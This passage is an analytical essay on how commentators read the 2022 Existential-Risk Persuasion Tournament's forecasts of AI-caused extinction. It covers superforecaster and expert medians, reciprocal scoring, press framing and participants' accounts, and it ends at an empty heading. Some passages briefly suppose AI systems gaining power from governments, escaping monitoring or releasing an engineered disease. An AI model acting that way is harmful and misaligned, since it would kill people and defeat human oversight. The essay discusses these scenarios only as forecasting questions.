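# How commentators interpreted the AI extinction forecasts of the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

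## The tournament and its AI figures

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran it from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the probability of disasters from nuclear weapons, pandemics, artificial intelligence and natural causes, debated their estimates online, and revised them. FRI published the results in July 2023 as a working paper of more than 700 pages, and a version later appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

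The two groups of participants were superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who helps run FRI, identified them in his earlier tournaments. The domain experts were people the organisers classed as expert in one of the risks, and the AI experts were those whose subject was AI.

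By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Nobody can check either forecast before the end of the century, or at all if humans go extinct. Much of the commentary since 2023 has therefore focused on which group to believe.

### Who took part and what they did

The XPT had 169 forecasters, and accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the table of forecasts in the same post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two numbers were almost certainly swapped, and the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of those experts worked on AI. The expert figure of 3% is the median forecast of 29 people, whom FRI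 found partly through its own professional networks.

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, described the procedure on a podcast published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
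2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and could revise.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read the forecasts and arguments of the other teams and made a last revision.

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

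The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023), an economic study that uses the tournament's forecasts of biological risk. Everyone had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and together they wrote more than five million words of argument.

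FRI took about six months to write its definitions. It defined extinction as humanity dying out or falling below 5,000 people, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) supplied the best-known earlier estimates, instead used "existential catastrophe", which includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition could cover AI systems taking permanent control of the world while leaving most people alive, which neither XPT question would count.

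The threshold of 5,000 also shaped the arguments. Hadshar reports that several teams thought killing nearly everyone would be very difficult logistically, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. This argument supports a low forecast for extinction but is much weaker against the possibility of a billion deaths, and both groups gave much higher forecasts for catastrophe.

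### What FRI paid for

Forecasting tournaments usually pay for accuracy. Once the outcome is known, the organisers score the forecasts and reward whoever came closest. They use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they really believe. FRI did this for the short-run questions and held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It also paid for persuasion, giving cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

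The usual method fails for a question about 2100, since few people will change their answer today for ten dollars in 78 years. A few months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed an alternative in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. On each long-run question in the XPT, participants gave their own estimate and two predictions, one of what the superforecasters would say and one of what the experts in the field would say. FRI scored only the predictions.

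This invented example uses squared error in place of the tournament's exact formula. Ana thinks the chance of AI extinction by 2100 is 10%. She knows that most people disagree with her, and predicts a median of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the AI experts. Ben thinks the chance is 0.4%. He predicts a median of 0.4% for the superforecasters and, because he assumes that the experts' views are close to his, 1% for the experts. The medians turn out to be 0.38% and 3%. In percentage points, Ana's squared errors are (0.5 − 0.38)² = 0.0144 and (4 − 3)² = 1, about 1.01 in total. Ben's are (0.4 − 0.38)² = 0.0004 and (1 − 3)² = 4, about 4.00 in total. The lower score wins, so Ana gets the prize, even though her own estimate is about 26 times the superforecasters' median and Ben's almost matches it.

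Rewarding forecasters for guessing a group's answer is meant to produce good forecasts because a careful group will tend towards the answer that the evidence supports, so the best way to guess its answer is to study the evidence oneself. The method therefore depends on the group being careful. Karger gives the example of someone paid to guess the view of a stranger in New York City on a hard question, who might just say 50% without learning anything about the question.

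Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Karger and colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them questions whose answers would soon be known. One group got no reward for accuracy, another earned money for closeness to the truth, and the third earned money for closeness to what a panel of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. So reciprocal scoring can replace ordinary scoring where both are possible, but the experiment could not show whether it still works for unprecedented events decades away.

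Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the method works only if more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth and forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say. They doubt the first condition holds for AI extinction, because they think forecasters have so little evidence to work with. The second won't hold in any future tournament, since forecasters can look up the medians that FRI has published.

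By Karger's account, FRI's report concentrates on participants' personal estimates, which were the only type of long-run answer that earned no money. Hadshar lists incentives among the things that set the XPT apart from ordinary expert surveys, and Clancy also says its forecasters had an incentive to perform well. Both describe the tournament fairly, but the 0.38% and 3% figures are what participants said they believed after months of argument, not products of reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring gave participants a reason to think about how others saw the question and gave FRI a way to rank them afterwards. Those who ranked highest tended to give lower estimates of risk.

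### The figures

These are the final medians for AI, from Hadshar's post.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
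| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The medians don't show how very widely the forecasts varied. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters' 75th percentile was only 1%, and their 25th was so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell it from zero on FRI's graph.

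The AI experts and superforecasters overlapped more than their medians suggest. The experts' 25th percentile is below the superforecasters' median, so at least a quarter of the 29 experts, or about seven people, gave a lower probability of extinction than the typical superforecaster. The experts' upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile, a much larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians. With so few experts, a few different recruits could have moved their median noticeably.

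Both groups' median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 fell during the tournament. In the first stage, when participants forecast alone, the medians were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The experts' median later fell by half. Karger is wary of attributing this to the superforecasters' arguments. He mentions news about AI safety during those months as another possible cause, and he thinks the statistical test behind the result deserves little weight because the forecasts were not independent of one another. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger called attrition a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but he was less worried about the final medians since, he argued, those who stayed had hardly changed their forecasts.

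### A ratio of eight, a difference of 2.6 points

Experts put the probability of AI extinction at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The experts' figure is about eight times as high (FRI's staff often say ten), and the difference is 2.6 percentage points. A newspaper could fairly report either that experts think AI extinction is eight times as likely as superforecasters do, or that both groups think humanity will very probably escape it, with experts at 97% and superforecasters at 99.6%.

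Whether the groups disagree more about the near future or the far future depends on whether one compares their medians by ratio or by difference. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters', but only 0.02 percentage points higher. For extinction by 2050, it is about 37 times as high, a difference of 1.1 points. For extinction by 2100, it is eight times as high, a difference of 2.6 points.

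The comparison between catastrophe and extinction also depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. By 2100, the ratio for catastrophe is smaller than for extinction, between five and six, but the difference is larger, at almost ten percentage points. The choice of measure also affects whether debate seems to have brought the two sides together. From the first stage to the last, the difference on extinction fell from 5.5 points to 2.6, which looks like real movement. The ratio fell from twelve to eight, which Karger, working in round numbers, described as no change.

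Whether to compare the forecasts by ratio or by difference in percentage points depends on how they will be used. The ratio matters when someone multiplies the probability by the size of the loss. In a world of eight billion people, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and the experts' 3% chance is an expected loss of 240 million. If a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk, its expected benefit is about eight times as large on the experts' figure, so a budget that seems too large on the superforecasters' estimate could seem too small on the experts'. A dispute between 50% and 60% is about four times as large in percentage points but would change the expected benefit by only a fifth.

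Differences between forecasts matter more when a risk must stay below a set limit. Karger's example is a government that wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe under 5%. If the superforecasters' 2% is right, the government has already met its goal, but if the experts' 12% is right, it has to cut the risk by more than half. For extinction, both groups' forecasts are below 5%, while a 1% limit would fall between them.

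For most purposes in the AI policy debate, the ratio seems the more informative of the two, because the stakes are so large that people multiply the probabilities by them. But when the lower number is tiny, a small change in it can change the ratio greatly. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million. Had it been one in 100,000, a difference hardly anyone could detect by introspection, the ratio would have been 20 rather than 200. The ratio for 2100 is more robust. Among participants who answered a further survey after the tournament, the tournament medians had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, a ratio of about nine.

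### AI extinction and extinction from any cause

FRI also asked about extinction from all causes together, and its announcement led with those answers. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 6% and 20%. The 6% comes from experts in all the fields, including those who study nuclear weapons and disease, while the 3% for extinction from AI comes from AI experts alone.

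People mix the two up, including people involved in the tournament. In the 2024 interview, Karger first gave the AI figures correctly, as 3% and 0.38%. He then discussed a remark by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at about 15% and considered that optimistic. He compared her estimate with figures of 1% and 6%. Later, when discussing a follow-up study about AI, he recalled the tournament's AI extinction result the same way: "I think it was 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters."

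The slip is understandable because these numbers recur in the results. Six percent is also the AI experts' median for AI extinction in the first stage. In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Someone who quotes 1% and 6% "for AI" could therefore be quoting a real result, but one that depends on the large assumption that AGI arrives by 2070.

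Sometimes the two sets of figures are just placed too close together. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post from the month of publication, moves from the threat of AI turning on humans directly to the superforecasters' 9% and 1%. The post does not call these AI figures, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for such.

Replacing the AI extinction figures of 0.38% and 3% with the all-cause figures of 1% and 6% makes the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk look 2.6 times as high as it was and the experts' twice as high. It also widens the gap between the groups from 2.6 to 5 percentage points but shrinks the ratio from about eight to six. If a claim about what the XPT found on AI gives the superforecasters' figure as 1%, that is probably the figure for every cause combined.

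### Whose number to use

Many readers wanted a number to use in a calculation or decision without working through the arguments about AI themselves, and the tournament provided two. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, said that people who use such estimates often will not form their own view of the risk, so they will "want to defer somehow". Deference here means adopting another person's or group's estimate because of who they are, without judging the arguments oneself.

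Some readers deferred to the superforecasters. The blog post just mentioned does so in one sentence, citing their better track record. Clancy also leans toward the superforecasters, after a much longer discussion, but on engineered pathogens rather than AI.

Others sided with the experts. Karger did not, but he explained their argument that the superforecasters' record of predicting elections and commodity prices in ordinary times may matter little if AI is changing so fast that only the people working at its frontier understand where it is going.

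Narayanan and Kapoor called the XPT the best exercise of its kind so far and did not object to such forecasting as research. But they objected to governments acting on the results, because they saw nothing that made either group's median forecast better than a guess. A policymaker who accepts this can't defer to anyone's forecast and has to assess the underlying arguments instead.

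## July 2023: how the organisers and the press presented the gap

When FRI published its results in July 2023, it described the disagreement at length and did not tell readers which group to believe. The full report, Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), stresses "large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence of beliefs" in its abstract.

In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute added that the groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war, and that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. If an AI expert's 10% came only from knowing about AI, it is hard to see why the same person would also give above-average estimates for biological risks. The correlation may mean that some people expect disaster more readily than others, in which case part of the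 gap is a difference of temperament. But it could also arise because people who expect very capable AI this century reasonably raise their estimates of the other risks, since AI might help people build pathogens or weaken nuclear deterrence.

### FRI's verdict

Hadshar ends the post on the AI results by saying that it is "unclear" what the forecasts show about AI risk. Hadshar cites the superforecasters' record in their favour and suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but adds that there is little evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects, long horizons or events unlike any they have forecast before.

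In the post, Hadshar gives no matching argument in the experts' favour, such as that people who study AI systems notice things a generalist would miss. The case for the experts therefore consists only of doubts about the superforecasters. Hadshar also warns that the right conclusion depends on which group the reader already expects to be more accurate. That is honest, but it does not help readers who hoped to learn from the tournament which group to trust.

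The post's layout is less neutral than its verdict, and a hurried reader will remember the superforecasters' lower numbers. The first four of the seven points in the opening summary give only the superforecasters' views, starting with their 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030. Comparisons between AI and other risks also use the superforecasters' medians unless Hadshar notes otherwise, because the experts on AI, nuclear weapons and disease were different people and their medians are hard to compare.

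Hadshar's main table, however, sets the tournament's medians beside earlier estimates of AI risk, and the superforecasters look like the outliers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk at 5% by 2070, and users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put it at 1.9% by 2100. Only one of the estimates listed, Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120, was below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some of the higher estimates use broader definitions that include permanent loss of control, so they are less comparable than they look.

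One of Hadshar's comparisons is wrong. According to the post, superforecasters and Toby Ord agree on the ratios between risks but not on their size, with AI roughly ten times as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war, and nuclear war ten times as likely as natural disasters. Ord's figures in the same post are 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of a hundred. The superforecasters' figures for 2100 are 0.38% and 0.074%, a ratio of about five. The two do roughly agree on nuclear war and natural disasters. They disagree about the size of the AI risk relative to the other risks as well as its absolute level, so the superforecasters were further from Ord than FRI's summary suggested.

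### The better predictors gave lower risks

FRI did report one finding that could favour the low figures. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. Hadshar shows the size of this difference for AI by separating out the best-scoring fifth of each group.

| Group | Number | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
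|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring experts' median for extinction by 2100 is less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole, and lower than the median for all superforecasters. Hadshar finds it plausible that skill at predicting other people goes with accuracy in general, and argues that if so, readers should give these lower forecasts more weight. The argument has some appeal, because a person who can accurately say what both camps believe has probably followed both camps' arguments.

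Hadshar then gives a caveat that considerably weakens the comparison between groups. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and this may just be because they knew each other. They are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

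That caveat cannot explain why, among the experts themselves, the better predictors were less worried. The explanation could be that people tend to assume others think roughly as they do. Suppose every expert guesses that the superforecasters' median is half the expert's own estimate. An expert whose own estimate is 10% guesses 5% and misses the true median of 0.38% by more than four and a half percentage points. An expert whose estimate is 0.8% guesses 0.4% and is almost right. The second expert gets a much better score without having studied the question, or the superforecasters, any more carefully.

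There is some evidence that this happened. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-range risks. They connect this with a tendency to look for confirming evidence when nobody can check the forecast for decades. That may be right, but someone can misjudge what other participants think and still be right about AI.

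The sample is also small. The 0.24% is the median of five forecasts, so it is one expert's forecast. About seven of the 29 AI experts put extinction at 0.25% or less, and at least three of the five best scorers must have come from that group. If the five had been picked at random, this would happen about 7% of the time. The pattern also appeared among superforecasters and for the other risks, so it is probably not due to chance, but the exact figure for the experts is not reliable.

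A more important question is whether skill at predicting other forecasters is related to being right about 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, reports the experiment in which people paid to match superforecasters did as well as people paid for accuracy. The experiment's ten questions covered topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases, and all resolved in less than four weeks.

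The result is good evidence that a reciprocal-scoring bonus makes people try harder. FRI's finding depends on a different claim, that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also better judges of the truth. Hadshar cites some evidence for this on short-range questions but says it is unclear whether the link holds over longer periods.

There is reason to think it would weaken. In the 2021 experiment the superforecasters were by far the most accurate group. Their median error was −0.87, compared with −0.53 for members of the public rewarded for accuracy (lower is better), so predicting the superforecasters was nearly the same task as predicting the truth. For extinction by 2100, readers want to know whether the superforecasters are close to the truth. Treating skill at predicting superforecasters as a sign of good judgement, and then using it to support their low numbers, comes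 close to assuming the answer. The mathematical case for the method has the same weakness, because Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster gets an independent and unbiased signal of the truth. If the superforecasters share a mistaken belief, such as that AI progress is mostly hype, the people who best predict their median will be those who know about that belief or hold it.

Before the tournament, Tetlock and his co-authors had sensibly proposed treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies", and giving them credit only where they reduced noise or bias or predicted outcomes that people could check. They also intended reciprocal scoring for selected groups of highly accurate forecasters predicting each other, and the XPT's experts were not such a group. Later evidence has not supported the low figures either. By 2025 the answers to 38 near-term questions were known, and the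 Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported correlations close to zero between accuracy on them and long-run estimates of risk.

So the finding is at best a weak reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. FRI did not treat it as decisive in 2023, and Karger still declined to choose a group in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024.

### Extinction if human-level AI arrives

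FRI's five takeaways left out two results that bear on how deep the disagreement went. One came from the survey after the tournament, which asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports answers from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts, and compares them with the same people's tournament forecasts, which 21 of the experts had given.

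| What participants estimated | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

FRI's definition of AGI also covered AI that changes the world as profoundly as replacing human labour would. FRI defined transformative AI as AI that raises world output in some year to more than 15% above the previous record.

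According to Hadshar's summary, superforecasters more than quadruple their extinction forecasts when they assume AGI or transformative AI. If so, their forecasts were low in large part because they doubted that such AI would arrive within the forecast period, and a superforecaster who became convinced that it would arrive would have to raise their forecast a long way towards the experts'.

However, FRI's survey question asked for the chance of human extinction given AGI by 2070 without specifying a cause, so an answer could include nuclear war or engineered disease. In the tournament, the superforecasters had already given a median of 1% for extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AGI. Comparing the survey result with that 1% would show no increase. This probably understates the effect of assuming AGI, because the 78 who answered the survey had lower AI forecasts than superforecasters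 as a whole and may have had a lower all-cause median too. Still, "more than quadruple" compares extinction caused by AI with extinction from any cause, so the true increase could be much smaller.

Comparing the groups with each other is safer, since both answered the same question. With AGI assumed, the experts' figure for 2100 is still six times the superforecasters', so the two groups disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be as well as when it would come. The figures for 2200 suggest that they also disagreed about how quickly AGI could threaten everyone. Between 2100 and 2200, the superforecasters' estimate rises from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rises only from 6% to 7%. Some of the superforecasters' increase must reflect another hundred years of ordinary dangers, but it also fits a belief that AGI would take generations to threaten everyone. By 2200, assuming transformative AI, the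 medians are 3% and 5%, a much smaller gap than the one in the headlines.

### Where both groups would put the money

FRI also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide resources among the risks. It asked about three cases: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes.

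Superforecasters and experts each answered three questions in two surveys, and AI got the largest share in eleven of the twelve sets of answers. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, when they put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests this is because participants thought AI was underfunded at the time. In that case, the next dollar should go to AI even if nuclear weapons deserve more money overall.

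This follows from their other forecasts, even though they put AI extinction at only 0.38%. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, and 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens, which they put at 0.01%. But they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, at 4% against 2.13%. A superforecaster worried mainly about extinction would therefore put AI first, while one worried about catastrophes might choose nuclear weapons.

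For a foundation already committed to reducing global catastrophic risks, the choice between the two groups may matter less than the gap suggests, since both would give the next grant to AI. This agreement doesn't help a finance ministry weigh AI safety against hospitals, because FRI asked participants to divide a fixed sum among the catastrophic risks. A participant could put AI first and still think the whole sum would do more good elsewhere.

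### The press

The Economist published *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* on 10 July 2023, with the subheading "Professional 'superforecasters' are more optimistic about the future than AI experts". The article opens in 1945 with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who offered his colleagues a bet on whether the first nuclear test would set the atmosphere on fire. It notes that another physicist, Hans Bethe, had calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. It then turns to the open letter of May 2023, in which prominent AI figures called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

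Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes a passage from The Economist that gives the median forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe and extinction by the end of the century. Digital Watch is a Geneva-based service that follows digital policy. The Economist used the AI figures, whereas FRI's announcement led with the all-cause ones.

The Economist's framing leans slightly towards the superforecasters, though it doesn't advise readers to side with them. It calls them "professional", which puts them on a par with the experts, and it opens with a story about a fear of apocalypse that proved groundless. The comparison with 1945 is weaker than it looks, because Bethe could work out the answer from known physics and neither group in the tournament could do anything similar. The word "optimistic" also makes the disagreement sound like a difference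 in mood, when the participants had spent months arguing about whether advanced AI would come and whether it could kill everyone.

Digital Watch also summarises The Economist's explanation of the gap. Superforecasters accepted that AI could make other dangers worse but were less sure about the specific risks it posed. The groups also differed over how society would respond to such risks and over the limits of human intelligence in dealing with them. Some of this matches the arguments teams wrote during the tournament. Hadshar reports that participants with low forecasts expected governments to regulate AI successfully and people to keep it away from critical systems, while those with high forecasts expected people to hand over control because it would be efficient, and thought rapid progress could leave humans unable to keep up.

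Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' low forecasts. Being unsure what AI might do is not in itself a reason to give extinction a very low probability, and someone with no idea would hardly choose 0.38%. The superforecasters' answers were also much less spread out than the experts'. More likely, most superforecasters thought extinction required a long series of unlikely events. Digital Watch reprinted only medians, which makes the "AI experts" sound as if they agreed with each other.

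Some notices did not mention the two groups. Penn Today's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, an item from the University of Pennsylvania's news service, directed readers to The Economist with a single sentence, which credited Tetlock with a working paper that "forecasted the probability of an Armageddon caused by artificial intelligence". The paper reported the forecasts of 169 other people on several risks, and its main result was that they disagreed. A reader of the notice would suppose that Tetlock had estimated the probability himself.

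The article that most clearly favoured the superforecasters was carried by Big Think from its sister publication Freethink. It described them as people who may know little about the subject but have a general toolkit for thinking about probabilities and a proven record on short-term questions. Citing Tetlock's research, it added that they are "often even more prescient than experts". His earlier tournaments support that claim, but in an article about human extinction it encourages readers to prefer the superforecasters on AI as well. FRI had warned that there was little evidence their accuracy extended to such questions.

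## 2023: participants and researchers who discounted the superforecasters

FRI's report gave the forecasts and the arguments behind them, but readers couldn't check the quality of the debate. In July 2023 participants began to describe it, mostly in online comments, and much of what they wrote was unflattering. Their accounts gave readers a reason to discount the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast, though the most detailed account gave little reason to trust the experts' 3% either.

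### McCluskey's account

Peter McCluskey's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) is a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long worried about AI. McCluskey took part in the tournament as a superforecaster but disagreed with many of the others about AI.

He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. As far as he could tell, the experts had qualified by publishing something respectable about one of the risks. He expected them to be more accurate than pundits or politicians, but perhaps not by much. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He wasn't sure FRI could have found better experts, because taking part offered too little money or prestige to attract the very best.

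McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and some of the others knew more. One superforecaster mentioned in an online comment that they had a doctorate in machine learning. They were a firm sceptic, arguing that killing every human is very hard and that society adopts new technology slowly.

Many of the superforecasters McCluskey debated suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They also remembered technologies such as the internet, which had raised economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey understood why someone who followed AI through the news would think this way, since for 75 years AI had seemed about 30 years away. He believed the industry had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it, but he couldn't get the sceptics to look closely enough to see why.

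He also said he had little evidence to show them. He wanted to measure how much human thinking the most general AI system could replace. His impression was that the share had risen from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, but he had failed to back this up with solid evidence, so a careful sceptic could reasonably have remained unconvinced.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. The growth forecasts fit this guess, as the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that annual economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 25%.

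McCluskey's main success was with a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect. The participant later joined the online discussion, still a sceptic, and listed about twelve things that would all have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity. These included the invention of AI far more capable than people, great advances in robotics, governments giving up power to AI, and a failure to monitor it.

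The participant used the list to explain why the two camps were so far apart. If each of twelve steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all twelve is 0.9¹², or about 28%. At 70% for each step, it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. People who differ only moderately about every step can therefore differ twentyfold about extinction. This position is more considered than dismissing AI as hype, but the method is weak because the answer depends on how many steps one lists and whether extinction requires them all. An AI that could release an engineered disease, for example, might not need governments to hand over power first.

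### How the debate was organised

McCluskey thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. The organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he found that discussion mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, and that reading other teams' summaries added almost nothing. He would have focused the debate on a few points, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals conflicted with ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

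Superforecasters also outnumbered the experts. McCluskey reports that 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts (two fewer than in Hadshar's table) and 44 other experts answered the question on AI extinction. Thirty-three superforecasters but only two AI experts answered an optional question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment. He suspected that the imbalance put mild peer pressure on the experts. If he was right, the fall in their median from 6% to 3% may partly reflect a wish to conform.

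McCluskey also thought the scoring encouraged groupthink. He understood that FRI would score long-run forecasts by how close they were to the median of other participants. FRI did not score participants' own estimates, but anyone who read the rules as he did had a reason to move their estimates towards the median they expected.

### Whom McCluskey trusted instead

During the tournament the superforecasters became more sceptical about AI, moving away from the experts. McCluskey called this "clear evidence for AI skepticism" but didn't know how much to change his own mind. Neither group seemed to him to know much that he didn't, so he thought most of the changes might have been "the blind leading the blind".

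McCluskey gave more weight to leading AI researchers who had changed their opinions since the tournament, naming Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and in 2023 both said publicly that they had become much more worried. They had the technical knowledge that McCluskey found missing in the tournament, and a change of mind can tell an outsider more than a long-held view, because something must have prompted it. But looking only at researchers who changed their minds leaves out those who didn't, such as LeCun, who continued to dismiss the danger.

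McCluskey also gave weight to speculative arguments in his own forecasts. When the organisers confirmed that an alien invasion would count as a natural cause, he raised his estimate of extinction from natural causes by 2100 from 0.01% to 2%, twice the median superforecaster's figure for extinction from all causes. His main concern was that some kind of alien police force might be watching Earth from nearby and grow nervous about human plans to settle other star systems. He was clearly more willing than most superforecasters to base a forecast on an argument with no precedent behind it, and this difference probably explains part of the disagreement about AI.

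### Other participants' accounts

Several participants described problems worse than a lack of expertise. One, who was not a superforecaster, believed that FRI had classed them as one. A member of their team thought extinction could happen only if God decided to end the world. Only about a third of the team joined the discussion.

Another participant, who had given AI extinction a 22% chance, saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One person predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. A third participant, apparently on a different team, reported equally baffling answers and concluded that FRI had not been strict in choosing superforecasters.

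One participant's account also raised doubts about the experts. A software engineer who had heard of the tournament through a blog assumed that FRI had counted them as an expert, and was surprised to be accepted. They forecast a 3% chance of extinction from AI, the same as the experts' median. Although AI was improving faster than expected, they lowered their forecast to between 2% and 2.5% after ChatGPT came out, because it suggested to them that a very capable AI need not have goals of its own.

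One sceptic broadly agreed with McCluskey's criticisms but applied them to people worried about AI. In the sceptic's experience, most of them had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious objections to their view.

Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, described how the format wore them down. They recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. They had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes often seemed hastily written.

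Some participants had better experiences. One remembered teammates giving detailed, well-supported reasons and discussing AI at length, though few people changed their minds. An expert who commented on McCluskey's post said they had persuaded "quite a few people" to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, though the overall change was small.

These stories show that some answers were absurd and that discussion in some teams was thin, but not how common either problem was. Perhaps a dozen of the 169 participants wrote them, each had seen only part of the tournament, and people who found it frustrating had more reason to write. Participants are also likely to find the other side's reasoning shallow, as both sides did here.

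The stories also don't show which way the bad answers pushed the results. FRI reported medians, which a few wild answers hardly affect. Three quarters of the 88 superforecasters gave 1% or less, so even without the 40 lowest answers, the median would have been no higher than about 1%. A few impostors or careless forecasters can't explain why the superforecasters' median was so far below 3%.

Most superforecasters may have given AI too little thought and settled on a low number by default. This would be a more serious problem, because removing a few bad answers would not correct it. McCluskey hinted at a general lack of effort when he wrote on a funding website that another participant was "more competent and diligent than most superforecasters".

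### FRI's reply on effort and dropout

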